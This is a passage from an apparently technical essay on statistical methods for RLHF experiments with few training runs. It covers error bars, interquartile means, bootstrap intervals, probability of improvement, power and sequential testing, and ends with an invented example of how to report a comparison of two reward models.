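Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, modified GRPO to spread the rewards for a group of responses further apart while keeping their order and average. They trained each algorithm four times with each of two reward models, and plotted the mean gold reward at eight evenly spaced checkpoints throughout training, with a band of one standard deviation on either side. The modified algorithm reached a higher gold reward after the same number of steps. Such a plot shows whether the lead depends on when training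 stops. However, the eight points on each curve come from the same four runs, so they are not independent evidence of a lead.

Whether such bands overlap depends on what they show. The table assumes that the runs with two reward models have the same standard deviation $s$, and gives the gap between the means at which the two bands stop overlapping. The last row instead gives the gap at which the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

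| Bars show | 3 runs each | 4 runs each | 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard error | 1.15 $s$ | 1.00 $s$ | 0.63 $s$ |
| One standard deviation | 2.00 $s$ | 2.00 $s$ | 2.00 $s$ |
| 95% interval for each mean | 4.97 $s$ | 3.18 $s$ | 1.43 $s$ |
| Gap needed for significance | 2.27 $s$ | 1.73 $s$ | 0.94 $s$ |

With four runs each, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, bands of one standard deviation that don't overlap indicate a significant difference at that checkpoint. With three runs each, a lack of overlap isn't quite enough. Standard error bars can be well apart when the difference isn't significant, and 95% intervals can overlap when it is. A plot is therefore almost impossible to interpret if its caption doesn't identify the type of error bar. The best single result to report is the confidence interval for the difference itself.

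### Interquartile means and the bootstrap

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) addressed a similar shortage of runs in research on video games. An algorithm learns each game separately, and the computation required had led researchers to do only a few runs per game. Most papers compared mean or median scores across all games and ignored the uncertainty. A few games with extreme scores can dominate the mean, while the median would stay the same even if nearly half the games had a score of zero (Google's *RLiable*, 2021).

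Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean instead. Researchers put the scores from all games and runs on a common scale, sort them, drop the lowest and highest quarters and average the rest. With 20 games and three runs each, they would average the middle 30 of 60 scores. The interquartile mean is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean and needs fewer runs than the median for a precise result. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) uses the same calculation to compare methods across seeds and benchmarks.

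For a single task with three runs, the interquartile mean is of little use and can hide the collapse of one policy. It averages the middle half of the runs, which here is one and a half runs. If the win rates are 68%, 64% and 18%, code that can only drop whole runs drops none and returns the ordinary mean, 50%. Code that gives the highest and lowest runs a quarter of their normal weight returns 57%.

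They estimate uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples each game's runs separately. For each game, they draw as many runs as there were originally, allowing repeats, and then recalculate the overall score. They do this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

Bootstrapping three runs on one task gives only 27 equally likely draws. One draw contains the lowest score three times. It makes up 3.7% of all draws, more than the 2.5% that the interval leaves out at the bottom, and the same is true of the highest score at the top. The "95% interval" for the mean therefore always extends from the lowest score to the highest. If outcomes are symmetric around the true mean, all three runs fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so this interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that bootstrap intervals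 from three runs are too narrow, and that the method is less useful for a single task with few runs.

The problem is smaller with many games, because each game has its own independent runs. RLHF benchmarks don't have this advantage. If researchers train three policies and test each on nine tasks, they have 27 scores but only three training runs. A bootstrap that resamples each task separately could combine one policy's maths score with another's instruction-following score, as if they came from separate training runs. The errors would then partly cancel, and the interval would be too narrow. Researchers have to resample whole policies instead, keeping each policy's nine scores together, which again leaves only 27 possible draws (3 × 3 × 3).

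Dropping the highest and lowest quarters of scores can also remove the result that matters. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek experiment, the weak run differed from the others mainly on logic, and that low score might well have been dropped.

The probability of improvement is another of their measures. It is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of another on the same task. For a single task, researchers estimate it by comparing every run of A with every run of B:

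$$\hat{P}(A > B) = \frac{1}{n_A n_B}\sum_{i=1}^{n_A}\sum_{j=1}^{n_B}\mathbf{1}\left[s_{A,i} > s_{B,j}\right].$$

The bracket equals 1 if A's run scores higher, 0 if it scores lower and a half if the two tie. If A's policies have win rates of 68%, 64% and 18% and B's have 58%, 57% and 56%, then A wins six of the nine pairs, or 67%, but B has the higher mean, 57% against 50%. Someone who trains once is more likely to get a better policy with A, even though B's policies are better on average. The measure ignores the size of each win, so researchers should report it beside the difference in means. With three runs each, it is also very rough, because without ties it can only change in steps of about 11 percentage points.

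Researchers can combine these summaries. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) reports means and standard deviations alongside interquartile means, bootstrap intervals and the probability of improvement for every pair of methods. But for a PPO comparison of two reward models with three runs each, the six individual scores and a t-interval for the difference will usually be more informative than any of these.

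### When a single run is enough

Some claims need only one run. If a developer releases a particular policy and claims that it answers better than a rival, the relevant evidence is a careful evaluation of that policy. One run can also prove that something is possible. If one policy exploits a reward model, that reward model has a flaw, even if policies trained with nine other seeds do not exploit it.

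Claims about recipes are harder to support, but the compute required can make repeated runs difficult. Singhal and colleagues needed two GPUs for about 16 hours to train one PPO policy, or about 32 GPU-hours, although they used adapters to save memory. At that rate, one run against each of ten reward models would take 320 GPU-hours, and three runs against each would take 960. Many laboratories could supply the extra 640 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues' runs took 16,000 GPU-hours each, and at that scale two extra runs for each of the ten reward models would take another 320,000 GPU-hours.

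A large search can quickly use up a compute budget. To compare RLHF algorithms, Spangher and colleagues trained more than 3,500 policies from 2-billion-parameter models, which took over 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips. They do not report how many seeds they used per setting. Training every policy three times would have taken over 90,000 TPU-hours.

But they didn't need to repeat every run. They picked the best setting for each of sixteen algorithms in each of three experimental set-ups, which makes 48 winning settings. Running each of these twice more would have added 96 runs, less than 3% of the total, and shown how much of each winner's score came from a lucky seed.

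A wide search can also provide evidence without any repeats. Singhal and colleagues argued that the settings in their experiments "themselves serve as additional datapoints". In all eight cases where training still worked despite their attempts to limit length, the policy wrote longer answers than the starting model. If longer and shorter answers were equally likely, this would happen once in 256 times. The trend is convincing even though each case has a different setting, but the ranking of the methods is not. On one dataset, three methods had win rates of 49%, 48% and 45% against ordinary PPO, and with 500 test prompts the standard error from the prompts alone is about 2 points.

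The same reasoning can improve a comparison of two reward models. A researcher could train once with each reward model at five different KL penalties, instead of using five seeds at one penalty. Both designs take ten runs. The five differences in score between the reward models include variation from the seed, so their scatter gives a valid interval for the average advantage over that range of penalties. The result would also apply to more than one setting. But the researcher couldn't tell whether a surprising score came from the penalty or the seed.

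Spangher and colleagues found that GRPO, DPO and two versions of REINFORCE (a simpler policy gradient algorithm) all had higher win rates than PPO on both tasks, whichever of two judges compared the answers. But all the comparisons on each task use the same PPO policy, so one unlucky PPO run could make every rival look good. They chose 200 test prompts with a power calculation, which covers the judging of a finished policy but not the variation between training runs.

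### How large an effect has to be

A single run per recipe can also be enough if the effect is far larger than the known spread between runs. *Decoupling Perception from Description* provides useful examples because it states the limits of its evidence. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions about measurements over time, such as weather records. They ran every version of the recipe once and explain that their intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of test questions but not from the training seed.

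The full model scored 0.288 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much three parts of the recipe added to this score. The last column gives the smallest standard deviation between runs at which the 95% interval would reach zero, assuming both versions vary equally.

| Part of the recipe | Gain in score | Standard deviation that would erase significance |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised warm-up before GRPO | 0.288 | 0.10 |
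| GRPO training | 0.057 | 0.020 |
| Training questions from an outside dataset | 0.019 | 0.003 |

The first gain is too large to be explained by any plausible variation between ordinary runs. The second probably is too, if this score varies about as much as accuracy did in other GRPO studies, where the standard deviation was often 0.005 to 0.015. The third gain is statistically significant by the paper's own test ($p = 0.028$), but a very small variation between runs could explain it.

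The version without the warm-up scored almost zero, but even a drop that large could in principle be an occasional collapse, like those in Huang and colleagues' smallest models. Repeating the failed version once would help a great deal, because a recipe that collapses in 20% of its runs has only a 4% chance of collapsing twice in a row.

Researchers who call an effect "far above the noise" should also name the runs they used to estimate the noise.

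### Cheaper than repeating everything

Researchers who can do only a few extra runs should usually use them for the baseline, the reward model that every candidate has to beat, because its runs count in every comparison and also provide an estimate of the spread. If the baseline runs have a standard deviation of $s$, the 95% interval for the difference between one new run and their mean has a margin of $4.97s$ with three baseline runs, as in the comparison with Li and colleagues' single PPO run. The margin falls to $3.04s$ with five baseline runs and $2.37s$ with ten. Running nine candidates once each and the baseline five times takes 14 runs, compared with 30 for running all ten reward models three times. Researchers can then do more runs for the candidates that stand out.

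Like pooling, this method assumes that all the reward models have about the same spread, and a single good run would not reveal that a candidate sometimes leads to collapse. Testing nine candidates also gives nine chances of a false positive. Holm's correction accounts for this by setting stricter thresholds for the smallest p-values. *Decoupling Perception from Description* applied it to ten main comparisons, for which the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on until one fails.

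Another option is to measure the spread between runs with smaller models. Twenty PPO runs of the size Singhal and colleagues used would take 640 GPU-hours, about 4% of one of Khatri and colleagues' runs, although the two teams used different GPUs. The researcher then has to state the assumption that makes the small runs relevant, for example that the standard deviation of the win rate is no larger at 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion.

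That assumption can be wrong. Huang and colleagues saw over-optimisation only in their smallest policies, so a small-scale estimate could be much too high for larger ones. It could also be too low, especially if the small runs are shorter. Raoof and colleagues' main run collapsed late in training, which a short trial would have missed. Repeating the full-size run once provides a rough check. If the small-scale standard deviation $\sigma$ also applies to the large model, two large runs should differ by less than 2.77 $\sigma$ 95% of the time. A larger gap is a reason to discard the estimate, though a smaller gap only weakly supports it.

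The third way to save runs is to begin with a few and add more only if the result is unclear. Doing this without a plan increases the risk of a false positive. Suppose a researcher compares two equally good reward models at the 5% significance level, doubles the number of runs if the difference isn't significant, and tests again. Even if the spread between runs is known, the chance of finding a false difference in either test is about 8%, and each further test raises it.

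A rule fixed in advance solves this. The researcher could run PPO three times with each reward model and stop if $p$ is below 0.025, and otherwise add three runs each and test all twelve at the same level. The overall chance of a false positive is then at most 5%. The means have to differ by slightly more at each stage, by 2.85 pooled standard deviations instead of 2.27 after three runs each, and by 1.52 instead of 1.29 after six. Stopping early because the gap is too small to matter in practice doesn't increase the false positive rate.

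Researchers who do more runs after a promising first result should also report the new runs separately, because the first run's high score is often why they continued.

### An example

Here is how researchers might report an invented comparison of two reward models, including one failed run:

> We ran PPO five times against each of two reward models, A and B, starting from the same checkpoint. The seed changed the prompt order and the sampled responses. Before training, we chose one KL penalty for both reward models and decided to evaluate every policy after 2,000 steps. On 2,000 test prompts, policies trained on A won 63.1%, 61.4%, 64.0%, 62.2% and 60.8% of comparisons with the starting model, with KL divergences of 18 to 23. Policies trained on B won 58.9%, 60.3%, 57.6%, 59.5% and 31.2%. The first four had KL divergences of 20 to 26, and the last reached 71 and produced repetitive phrases.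 The mean win rates were 62.3% for A and 53.5% for B, a difference of 8.8 points (95% Welch t-interval over training runs: −6.7 to 24.3). Without the failed run, which we excluded only after seeing the results, the difference is 3.2 points (1.3 to 5.1). A therefore led to better policies among the runs that did not collapse, but five runs each are too few to show whether B causes more collapses. We trained each reward model once, so these results compare two checkpoints and not the methods that produced them.
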